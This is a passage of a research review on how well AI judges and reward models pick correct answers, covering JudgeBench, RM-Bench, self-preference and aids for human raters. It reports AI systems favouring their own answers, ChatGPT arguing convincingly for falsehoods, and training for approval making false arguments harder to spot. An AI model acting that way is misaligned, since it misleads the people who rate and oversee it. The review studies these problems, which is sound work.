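Tan and colleagues compare their scores with 50% and describe GPT-4o as just slightly better than random guessing. That is fair only if guessing is defined as in the last row of the table. GPT-4o's 56.6% is more than twice the 25% that flipping a coin would get. They also place nearly all of the specially trained judges well below the random baseline. Seven of those judges scored between 25% and 40%, which is poor but no worse than flipping a coin. Only PandaLM, at 13.1%, was clearly below 25%.

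The rule also favours reward models. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order makes no difference and guessing earns it 50%. The five reward models in the study scored between 59% and 64%, about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 64.3%. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that a small specialised model can judge as well as a much more powerful general model. But some of the similarity comes from the scoring rule, because Claude could lose points by changing its verdict when the answers were swapped and the reward models could not. On the coding pairs, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%.

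### Judging and solving

The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what made judges more accurate. GPT-4o scored 50.9% when the prompt asked only for a choice, and 56.6% when it had to write its own answer to the question first. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before replying, reached 75.4%. The researchers later added o3-mini, which judged better when it reasoned more, scoring 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest.

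A judge may have to solve much of a problem itself to find the error in a hard solution. To test this, Tan and colleagues gave four models the same questions without any answers and compared how often the models solved the questions with how often they judged the pairs correctly.

| Model | Solves, all | Judges, all | Solves, coding | Judges, coding | Solves, maths | Judges, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
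| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 88.1% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 26.2% | 37.5% | 64.3% |

The four models rank in the same order at solving and at judging. The near match between their overall percentages is less meaningful, because guessing scores 25% on the judging task and much less on the solving task. GPT-4o was also bound to solve roughly half of the questions, because the researchers had kept only those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

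The difference between the models' solving and judging ability is clearer within individual subjects. All four models were better at writing correct programs than at telling a correct program from a faulty one, while in maths they were better at judging. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors in maths are generally easier to identify. There are only 42 coding pairs, but Gemini's 38-point gap is too large to be chance.

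A judge that can solve a problem may still pick the wrong answer to it. GPT-4, for example, could solve an inequality problem from 2023 but picked the wrong answer when judging.

### Scores in 2026

Li and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, testing 17 judges on JudgeBench and on 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, an older and more general test. They were mainly interested in JEV, a commercial judge that returns a verdict and a probability but no written reasoning. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

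The labels in RewardBench come from different kinds of sources. Some pairs contain a working and a buggy version of the same code, while others come from preference datasets or test whether a model refuses harmful requests. A high score on RewardBench is therefore weaker evidence that a judge can recognise correct answers than a high score on JudgeBench is.

| Judge | RewardBench, one order | JudgeBench, one order | JudgeBench, right in both orders |
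|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1% | 64.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.9% | 71.7% | 58.3% |
| JEV | 92.5% | 78.6% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 87.4% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 93.1% | 91.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| Skywork V2 (reward model) | 94.0% | 71.1% | |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 score less than two points apart on RewardBench but 21 points apart on JudgeBench. Anyone choosing a judge by its RewardBench score would hardly notice the difference, and might prefer Skywork to both. Nandakishore found a similar drop with different prompts. Skywork fell from 97.6% on RewardBench to 76.4% on JudgeBench, and Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, fell from 86.8% to 61.5%.

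The first two columns count a single presentation of each pair, so they can't be compared directly with the scores from 2024. The last column is closer to the old rule. When a judge changes its mind, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so:

right in both orders = average accuracy − ½ × share of pairs where the verdict changes

GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 26.3% of pairs, which is why its score drops by about 13 points. If GPT-4o had changed its verdict equally often in 2024, showing it each pair only once would have given it a score of about 70% instead of 56.6%. GPT-6 changed its verdict on only 0.9% of pairs, so the rule barely affects its score. The last column still isn't exactly comparable to the 2024 scores, because Li and colleagues allowed no ties and asked for no written reasoning in the reply. But these differences are very unlikely to account for a rise from 56.6%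 to 92.9%.

GPT-6's score may be close to the highest the test can measure. It disagreed with the label on 24 pairs. A member of the research team reviewed these without seeing the labels, a language model made a second pass, and one of the authors decided the cases where the two differed. The final human verdict agreed with the label in five pairs and with GPT-6 in two. In the other 17, the reviewers found no clear winner, often because both answers seemed acceptable. Some of those labels may still be right, since the questions are hard and the reviewers could have missed an error.

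JudgeBench has also been public since 2024, so its questions may have been in newer models' training data. GPT-6 did slightly worse on 400 pairs from PPE, another collection that matches a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. It picked the correct answer in 88.2% of them.

JEV's mistakes support the idea that judging an answer often requires solving the problem. JEV roughly matched GPT-6 when the verdict depended mainly on reading the text, for example when deciding whether supplied evidence supported an answer. It trailed by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on maths and 28 on logic puzzles. LLMBar shows the same division on a smaller scale. JEV matched GPT-6 on its ordinary pairs but trailed by 18 points on a set where the wrong output answers a similar but different instruction.

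A cheap judge can still be useful if its confidence shows which cases are hard. Li and colleagues accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence was at least 90% and otherwise used GPT-6's. On 1,610 new pairs, most of them from RewardBench, this combination was 93.4% accurate, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. On the JudgeBench pairs among them, GPT-6 decided 65% of the cases, so the saving was smaller, and the combination was less accurate than GPT-6 alone (92.2% compared with 93.0%).

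### A plain right answer against an elaborate wrong one

JudgeBench keeps style roughly equal, so it can't show what happens when style favours the wrong answer. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed *RM-Bench* to test this. They were dissatisfied with tests in which a strong model writes the better answer and a weak model the worse one, because a reward model can pass these by learning to recognise the strong model's style.

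RM-Bench covers chat, code, maths and safety. For the chat questions, the researchers had GPT-4o write a correct answer and then put factual errors into it, and people checked both versions. For code and maths, they sampled several answers from GPT-4o and used program tests and answer keys to find a right one and a wrong one. Each safety pair contrasts an appropriate refusal with a harmful answer, or a helpful answer with an unnecessary refusal, so the safety labels concern behaviour rather than factual correctness.

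GPT-4o then produced three versions of every answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings, lists and other formatting. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. The styles match in three, the right answer is more elaborate in three, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the other three.

In one example, a reward model scored answers about Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.48 to the right answer, which says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong, but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the end of the wrong answer changed the score more than the error had, raising it to 4.66.

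In 2024 one of the best reward models, an earlier version of Skywork, was right on only 46.6% of the comparisons in which the wrong answer was more elaborate. Flipping a coin would have done slightly better. Li and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with 500 of the prompts, showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results:

| Judge | Wrong answer more elaborate | Same style | Right answer more elaborate |
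|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.1% | 91.8% | 90.3% |
| JEV | 76.6% | 85.4% | 89.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 70.6% | 87.3% | 91.9% |

A judge that chose answers by style alone would score 0%, 50% and 100% across the three columns. One that ignored style would score the same in all three, as GPT-6 nearly does. Skywork's accuracy varies by 21 points depending on which answer is more elaborate, and JEV's by 13. If Li and colleagues had tested only answers in matching styles, Skywork would have looked slightly better than JEV.

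GPT-6 and JEV were prompted to put factual correctness first and not to prefer an answer merely for its length or confident style. A developer who uses GPT-6 with a vaguer prompt may get worse results than these. Skywork takes no such instructions.

GPT-6 also has a weakness on chat questions that its average doesn't show. These questions are the closest to what people ask on sites like Arena. With each pair shown once, GPT-6 picked the right answer in 86.8% of chat comparisons when both answers were written in matching styles, but in only 77.4% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Its scores on code and maths hardly changed. The chat figures cover 106 prompts, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

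The drop also doesn't prove that GPT-6 likes elaborate answers for their own sake. If it did, it should have done better than usual when the right answer was the elaborate one, but it scored 84.9%. The short versions are summaries, so they may leave out details that help a judge see why an answer is right. Li and colleagues also warn that rewriting an answer can change its meaning slightly. Still, GPT-6 picked the wrong answer in more than a fifth of the chat comparisons where the wrong answer was the more elaborate one.

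Misleading style also makes JEV's confidence less useful. In cases where JEV was at least 90% confident, it was wrong 1.5% of the time when the right answer was more elaborate and 7.9% of the time when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Sending only the uncertain cases to a stronger judge would miss those mistakes.

### Giving the judge the right answer

If judges fail mainly on questions they can't solve, giving them the solution should help. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* and found that a judge can agree well with human annotators overall and still struggle on the questions it could not answer itself. They recommend giving the judge a correct reference answer written by a person.

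The quality of the reference could matter more than the strength of the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, agreed with the annotators more often with high-quality references than GPT-4o did with model-written ones. This also suggests a limit to the prompt that improved GPT-4o's JudgeBench score, which has the judge write its own answer first. That answer serves as a reference, but it is wrong on the questions where the judge most needs help.

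The 2026 results fit this account. Li and colleagues had judges compare 150 multiple-choice replies with a trusted answer and decide whether each reply was correct, incorrect or gave no answer. GPT-6 matched the labels on 96.7% of replies, JEV on 94.0% and GPT-4.1 on 92.0%. The gap between GPT-6 and GPT-4.1 was about 5 points, compared with 21 on JudgeBench. The questions were different and probably easier, and nobody documented who had labelled the replies, so the smaller gap can't be attributed entirely to the trusted answers.

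Older judges made mistakes even when they had a reference answer. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024; Soumik's paper has the same title), 13 judges graded nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. The judges saw the accepted answers and only had to reply "correct" or "incorrect". Human graders agreed with their own majority verdict 98.5% of the time. On a scale that corrects for chance agreement, the humans scored 96 out of 100 and the best judge scored 88. Many judges sometimes rejected an answer that matched the reference word for word.

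Ranking the nine models was easier than grading individual replies. A simple program that checked whether the accepted answer appeared anywhere in the reply ranked the models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. On individual replies, it agreed with people much less than the best judges did, but its mistakes affected the models in similar ways and so barely changed their order. A judge that ranks models well may therefore still be unreliable for checking a single reply.

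Reference answers work best when a question has one short answer. For an open request, somebody has to decide which facts a good reply should contain, and a correct reply may include true statements that the reference leaves out. Writing references also takes human labour, which model judges were supposed to save.

### Prose with nothing to check it against

Li and colleagues also tested judges without a reference, on 200 replies of 20 to 400 words to general requests. People had labeled half of the replies as containing false or invented information. The judges saw only the request and the reply, and had to decide whether the reply contained such information.

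JEV agreed with the labels 53.5% of the time, GPT-4.1 mini 54.0% and GPT-5.4 56.0%. Guessing would give 50%. On 400 summaries, where they could also read the source document, the same judges were correct about 69% to 70% of the time. The summaries and their labels came from a different process than the first set, so the gap doesn't measure how much the document helped. Li and colleagues did not run GPT-6 on either set.

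Bad labels may explain some of the failure. The labels come from HaluEval, a dataset published in 2023, and another part of HaluEval contains many errors. In a sample of 240 short answers from that part, JEV and GPT-6 both disagreed with 26 of the labels, and the human review found that the judges were right about 24 of them. The labels for the general replies came from a different process, human annotation, so their error rate could be higher or lower.

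Random labelling errors alone probably don't explain such low scores. If one label in five were wrong at random, a judge that agreed with 56% of the labels would still be right only 60% of the time. Errors that are not random could lower the scores more. For example, if the annotators had missed false claims that the judges caught, the test would have counted those correct verdicts as mistakes.

The judges also had no access to the web, unlike the search agents that Arena uses to check facts. They had to rely on what they had learned in training, and a reply could contain many claims, any of which might be false. Their average confidence was still between 91% and 96%. JEV's confidence distinguished its right verdicts from its wrong ones no better than chance, so a developer could not have used it on these replies to decide which verdicts to send to a stronger judge.

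## Can tests with known answers replace human preference?

Tests with known answers can replace preference votes for checking whether a judge recognises correct maths, code or exam answers, but not for most advice, explanation and writing, which have no answer key. Some apparent faults in judges show up only when researchers use certain labels, so it is better to report accuracy and preference separately.

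### What votes can miss

The case for replacement is that judges can agree with human votes about equally often but differ widely in accuracy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on both kinds of label using Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which combines 16,038 Arena votes with 2,555 questions that have checkable answers. With one prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct answer in 68% of pairs, averaged over five subjects. With another prompt, its average fell to 59%, and its accuracy on maths fell from 86% to 63%. Its agreement with the votes hardly changed, at 67.3% with the first prompt and 65.3% with the second. A developer who looked only at votes would have had little reason to choose the better prompt.

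Scoring judges by their agreement with human votes can also rank smaller judges above larger ones. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare the answers in 4,000 Arena votes. Two cheap models agreed most with the voters: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a kappa of 0.30, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, with 0.27. The much larger Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.20. Ties don't explain this, since Opus declared fewer of them than either cheap judge.

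Han and Kim point out that the cheap judges' preferences are closer to the voters', which doesn't make their verdicts more correct. Han and Kim had no correctness labels, so Opus may have been right more often or may just have had different preferences. A test with known answers could distinguish these two possibilities.

Answer keys don't become stricter as people get used to better chatbots, the way Arena's voters did. They also make it harder for a judge to score well by favoring longer answers when both answers come from the same model, as in JudgeBench. In PPE's correctness set, always picking the longer answer was right 46% of the time overall and 31% of the time on programming.

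### Where answer keys run out

PPE's checkable questions cover general knowledge, maths, science, programming and instruction-following that a program can verify. There is no comparable answer key for whether somebody should accept a job offer, or whether an explanation of inflation suits a twelve-year-old. Even in Search Arena, most prompts asked for more than a simple fact.

An answer key usually covers only the final answer. A model can guess the right letter on a multiple-choice question and give nonsensical reasons for it. To limit this, Frick and colleagues generally dropped a question if fewer than 10% of a model's 32 attempts were correct. That removes some lucky guesses, but a judge can still get credit for preferring a bad explanation that ends with the right letter.

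Some answer keys are also wrong or ambiguous, as the review of GPT-6's apparent mistakes on JudgeBench suggested. Such errors matter most when testing the best judges. If 3% of labels are wrong, the errors make little difference to the score of a judge that fails on 40% of pairs, but they could account for almost half the apparent mistakes of a judge that fails on 7%.

A judge that does well on one kind of checkable question won't necessarily do well on another. With its better prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 86% of PPE's maths pairs, but only 58% of the instruction-following pairs and 54% of the programming pairs. On maths, a judge can solve the problem itself and look for the answer that matches. It can't use that method to decide whether a condolence letter is too formal, or how much detail a worried patient wants. Even GPT-6 did worse on ordinary chat questions when the wrong answer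 was more elaborate than the right one.

For some requests, preference is the right thing to measure. Someone who asks for an engaging blog post about Hawaii wants people to enjoy reading it, and votes measure that directly. An answer key could catch a wrong ferry timetable in the post but not a dull opening.

### Nine reward models put to use

Frick and colleagues also tested which set of labels better predicts the results of training with a reward model. They used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta chatbot. For each of 8,000 prompts, the chatbot wrote 16 answers and the reward model scored them. The researchers then trained the chatbot to imitate the highest-scoring answer and avoid one of the others.

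The researchers then put the trained chatbots on Arena for six days and collected 12,190 votes. The middle column shows how often each reward model had picked the correct answer in PPE's correctness set:

| Reward model | Picked correct answer | Arena rating of trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
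| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (original chatbot) | | 1178 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 61% | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced a chatbot that voters liked no better than the original. Accuracy at predicting individual human votes best predicted the final ratings. The correlation reached 0.80 when the researchers scored each reward model mainly on its weakest categories of prompt. For accuracy on the correctness set, the correlation was about 0.6, based on the figures in the table. With only nine reward models, the difference between 0.6 and 0.8 could easily be chance.

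The outcome was itself a set of Arena votes, so the result gives only limited support for validating judges on votes. A reward model that scores long answers higher, as voters do, will predict their votes well, and it will also train a chatbot that they like. If voters overlook an error, neither the prediction test nor the final rating penalises it. The training prompts also favoured preference, since 7,000 of the 8,000 came from Arena. Frick and colleagues explain the lower correlation for correctness by saying that correctness and human preference don't always align.

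The researchers repeated the comparison with style-controlled ratings as the outcome. The correlations for the human-preference set fell slightly, while those for the correctness set did not change. This suggests that style accounts for only a little of the human-preference set's advantage. If they had instead measured how many exam questions the trained chatbots got right, the correctness set would have had the built-in advantage. The experiment therefore shows only which test better predicts popularity, not accuracy.

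They also found that how well a reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots had almost no correlation with how well it worked in training, possibly because training depends on choosing between individual answers. This result matters whichever labels a developer uses.

### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Judges often prefer answers that they wrote themselves, which researchers call self-preference. Whether this counts as a bias depends on the labels used to decide which answers are better. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), a judge shows self-preference if it scores its own text higher than text by others that human annotators consider equally good. Arena reported in September 2026 that judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans prefer those answers. If this is a relative increase, a model that wins 40% of human votes would win 68% when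 it judges itself.

According to Han and Kim, Arena's analysis covered 12 judges and 1,460 comparisons, and most of the judges also favoured models from the same family. But human votes can't show whether a judge's extra preference is wrong. If voters prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain correct one, a judge that wrote the correct answer and picks it will have a higher measured self-preference. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) warn that earlier studies often confused real differences in quality with bias.

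To separate the two, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths, factual questions and programming tasks with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was right and calculated two figures:

Deserved share = own right answers picked / all own answers picked

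Undeserved rate = own wrong answers picked / all pairs where only the other answer was right

Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that was best at the tasks themselves, had a deserved share of 96.6% on maths. Its undeserved rate was 86%, so it usually chose its own answer even when that answer was wrong and the other was right. Both figures can be high because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose exactly one answer is right in each of 100 pairs, and the model's own answer is right in 95. If it picks its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five, its deserved share is 95/99, or 96%, and its undeserved rate is 4/5, or 80%.

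Even the undeserved rate may have little to do with who wrote the answer. A judge that makes a mistake on a problem will probably accept the same mistake in any answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They subtracted the judge's probability of picking the other model's wrong answer from its probability of picking its own. A positive difference is self-preference in the strict sense.

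| Judge | Test | Picks its own worse answer | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3% | +6.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 points |

The researchers reproduced four earlier studies in this way, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. They attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty about hard questions. The AlpacaEval results are less reliable than the reading results because AlpacaEval has no answer key, so three other AI models decided which answer was worse.

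A developer gets a wrong verdict in either case, but the remedies differ. If a judge favours its own answers because they are its own, a judge from another company should help. If it can't solve the problem, the developer needs a more capable judge or a reference answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning at length before the verdict made judges pick their own wrong answers less often, while Roytburg and colleagues found limited evidence that reasoning reduced the excess. Both findings could be right if reasoning mainly makes a judge more accurate about every model's answers.

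Other studies compare judges with one another. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, each of the eight judges placed its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, with a mean gap of 1.22 positions. Because every judge ranked the same text, the quality of the answers can't explain the gap by itself. But the study had no labels to show which judge was right, and the gap would appear both when a model gets a dose wrong and then approves its own error, and when it is the only model to get the dose right.

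Judges' apparent preference for answers from their own model family can disappear when both people and other judges serve as the baseline. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) started with each judge's scores and subtracted human scores for the same answers, then subtracted the average deviation of judges belonging to other families. None of the three families it tested showed a significant preference for its own answers.

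### Does the verdict change when the meaning changes?

Prose has no answer key, but researchers can edit it and see whether a judge responds. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose that a valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit changes only the wording and change its verdict when an edit changes what matters. They call this construct validity, a term from psychological testing for whether an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. A judge gets two scores:

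S = share of harmless rewordings that leave the verdict unchanged

R = share of relevant changes in meaning that change the verdict

Both S and R are necessary. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has a perfect S of 1, so it would look ideal if tested only on rewordings, but its R is 0.

The researchers applied this to checking whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Suppose a trial supports the claim that a drug may lower blood pressure in older men. Changing "older men" to "adults" makes the claim broader, and deleting "may" makes it stronger. Either edit can make a supported claim unsupported, and human annotators decided which edits did.

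Across seven judges, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so the judges were stable under rewording but missed about two thirds of the changes that should have altered their verdict. All seven detected widened claims more often than more strongly stated ones, by 12 percentage points on average. That fits the earlier evidence about assertiveness, since a judge that does not detect a missing "may" will not mark an answer down for unjustified confidence.

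The R of 0.319 depends partly on where the researchers set the cut-off between verdicts. Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers chose a cut-off that left the verdict unchanged for at least 90% of rewordings. A more sensitive cut-off would catch more changes in meaning but also react to more harmless rewordings. The edits were also very small, and all concerned one kind of error. Still, the method can test judges on prose that no exam covers, as long as people confirm what each edit did to the meaning.

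In the same paper, a program that saw only the surface form of two answers reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five existing public label sets, including 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. In RewardBench, the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs. Style can reveal the right answer even when the labels are correct, so test builders also have to check that right and wrong answers look alike.

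### When strong judges agree

If no labels exist, developers sometimes ask several judges and trust the answer that most of them pick. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges are wrong on the same pairs and converted the result into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

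Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, ρ was 0.21. That gives 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of the researchers' comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another when every judge's vote counted as separate evidence, but not when the test allowed for shared errors.

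Stronger judges were more accurate, but their errors overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 RewardBench pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote raised their accuracy from an average of 92% to just 93.3%.

Adding weaker judges isn't an easy fix. A panel of six strong and five weak judges had an effective number of 3.8, but its majority was right only 91.5% of the time, less often than the three strong judges.

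Wrong labels could explain part of the overlap, because every good judge will seem to make the same mistake when a label is wrong. Suppose 4% of labels are wrong, and each judge makes its own mistakes on 4% of pairs, independently of the others. Each judge will appear to fail on almost 8% of pairs, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation, but they tested this on the ten weaker judges, which make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect on the correlation.

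The problem is worse when the labels are single votes. In Han and Kim's study, three cheap judges all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of comparisons. If their disagreements had been independent, the rate would have been 3.5%. The excess could come from a bias the judges share, or from voters who clicked carelessly or missed an error. The same explanations could account for Arena's finding that voters agreed with its 12 judges only 60.6% of the time when the judges were unanimous.

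Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find mistakes the judges share. This is far less work than labelling everything, but the set has to resemble the questions the judges will face. A test of a hundred maths problems, for example, would be little help in finding shared mistakes in legal advice.

### Separate results for accuracy and taste

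These findings support using each kind of label for what it measures best. For maths, code and exam questions, developers can check judges against answer keys and program tests, and have people review the cases where strong judges disagree with the key. For advice and explanation, experts can check the claims in a sample of answers. Expert checking applies to far more comparisons than answer keys do, since most of those in Arena's factuality audit contained a checkable claim, but it is slow and expensive, and specialists miss errors too.

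Votes can then measure tone, layout and how enjoyable an answer is to read. They would measure these more cleanly if people compared only answers that had already passed a fact check. Voters could still prefer longer answers, but they would not see any answer in which the checkers had caught a false claim.

Reporting the results separately matters because an average can hide what a judge is good for. A judge that picks the correct answer 95% of the time and agrees with votes 60% of the time has the same average, 77.5%, as one that scores 80% and 75%. The first is better for marking maths homework, and the second may be better for choosing between two birthday poems. Arena's weighted ranking has the same drawback if readers see only the combined score.

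Separate results for correctness and preference don't settle what to do when the two conflict, and a developer who trains a chatbot usually has to combine them into a single reward. The developer could put correctness ahead of style, as JudgeBench does, by rejecting answers that fail a fact check and using preference to rank the rest. The votes would then have to penalise answers that are accurate but useless, as they must in Arena's ranking.

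## Which tools help human raters catch factual errors?

Search results with relevant quotations are the safest aid tested so far. In two studies, they made raters more accurate overall without making them less accurate on the claims that the AI system had misjudged. Model-written lists of possible flaws also help raters find errors, but some of the flaws are invented. An AI verdict with an explanation saves time, but people often follow it even when it is wrong. Debates between two models have had mixed results. Most of these studies asked people to check one answer or claim at a time, so they provide little direct evidence about preference votes.

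### Lists of possible flaws

A critique is a comment that points out a flaw in an answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid raters to write as many critiques as they could of short summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some raters also saw up to eight critiques from an OpenAI model, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

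Raters with this help found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. For model-written summaries, unaided raters found a flaw in 54% of cases and gave an average score of 5.6 out of 7, while raters with help found one in 78% of cases and gave an average of 4.9.

Some of those extra flaws could have been false alarms that the raters accepted too easily. To check, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Raters found that flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it, so they still missed more than half even with help. The people who wrote the summaries considered 71% of the critiques made with help valid, compared with 73% of those made without it, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest. Critiques about minor problems and missing content increased the most, while critiques about accuracy increased less.

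The researchers had first tried the same aid on comparisons between answers, which are closer to preference votes. Critiques written by people made raters significantly more accurate, but the smaller gains from model-written critiques could have been due to chance. Accuracy was measured against the combined judgment of five unaided raters, so if all five missed an error that a critique exposed, the better verdict would have counted as a mistake.

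OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to find bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug, which gave the researchers known errors to train and test on. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, yet CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. The researchers think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and also because they didn't know particular software libraries well enough.

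Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones and more trivial complaints. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest total:

reward model's score + m × number of passages criticised

A larger m favours longer critiques. The researchers don't know which setting would produce the best human labels, because finding out would mean collecting separate training data for each one.

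Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique improved it mainly by removing false alarms. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of unaided reviewers, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's alone. Their reviews also contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than unaided reviewers' did.

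CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, they showed the critique to another reviewer, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Part of this gap may exist because CriticGPT picked out worse answers, not because its critiques helped reviewers see the problems. The test also had no correctness labels, so some reviewers may have accepted a false critique.

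Newer checkers still miss many errors. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI system looked for mistakes in published AI papers. Researchers confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 mistakes it reported in a sample of 60 papers. But the system found only 60% of 90 mistakes they had planted. A rater who checked only the reported mistakes would have missed the other 40%.

### Evidence or an explanation

A tool can give raters the evidence and let them decide, rather than list flaws for them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared this approach with giving raters an AI explanation. They divided 80 crowd raters into five groups and gave each rater 20 claims, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers.

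One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages, and a third saw the claims with a short ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) explanation that labeled each claim true or false. ChatGPT received the same passages, and its verdicts were correct for 78% of the claims. The "ChatGPT right" and "ChatGPT wrong" columns in the table divide the claims by whether that verdict was correct, even for groups that never saw it.

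| What raters saw | Accuracy, all claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for and against | | 73% | 56% | |

Overall, the passages and ChatGPT's explanation helped raters equally well, and raters took less than half the time with the explanation. But when ChatGPT was wrong, raters who read its explanation did worse than guessing. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject.

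Raters agreed with ChatGPT less often when it was wrong (65% of the time) than when it was right (87%). They most often caught a wrong explanation by noticing that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim false and then gave facts that supported it. Better models will probably make this mistake less often. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training a model to win approval made its false arguments more consistent, which would remove the clue that these raters used.

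Raters who saw both the passages and ChatGPT's explanation took as long as those who saw only the passages. On claims ChatGPT got wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for raters who saw only the passages. That difference is uncertain because each group had only 16 raters, but there is no sign that raters reliably used the passages to correct the explanation.

Giving raters one explanation for a claim and one against it made them rely less on wrong answers, but it also made them less accurate when ChatGPT would have been right. Part of the problem was that ChatGPT could argue convincingly for a falsehood. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, when he ranks fifth. The supporting explanation repeated the wrong ranking and attributed it to Wikipedia.

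### How a good assistant can spoil the labels

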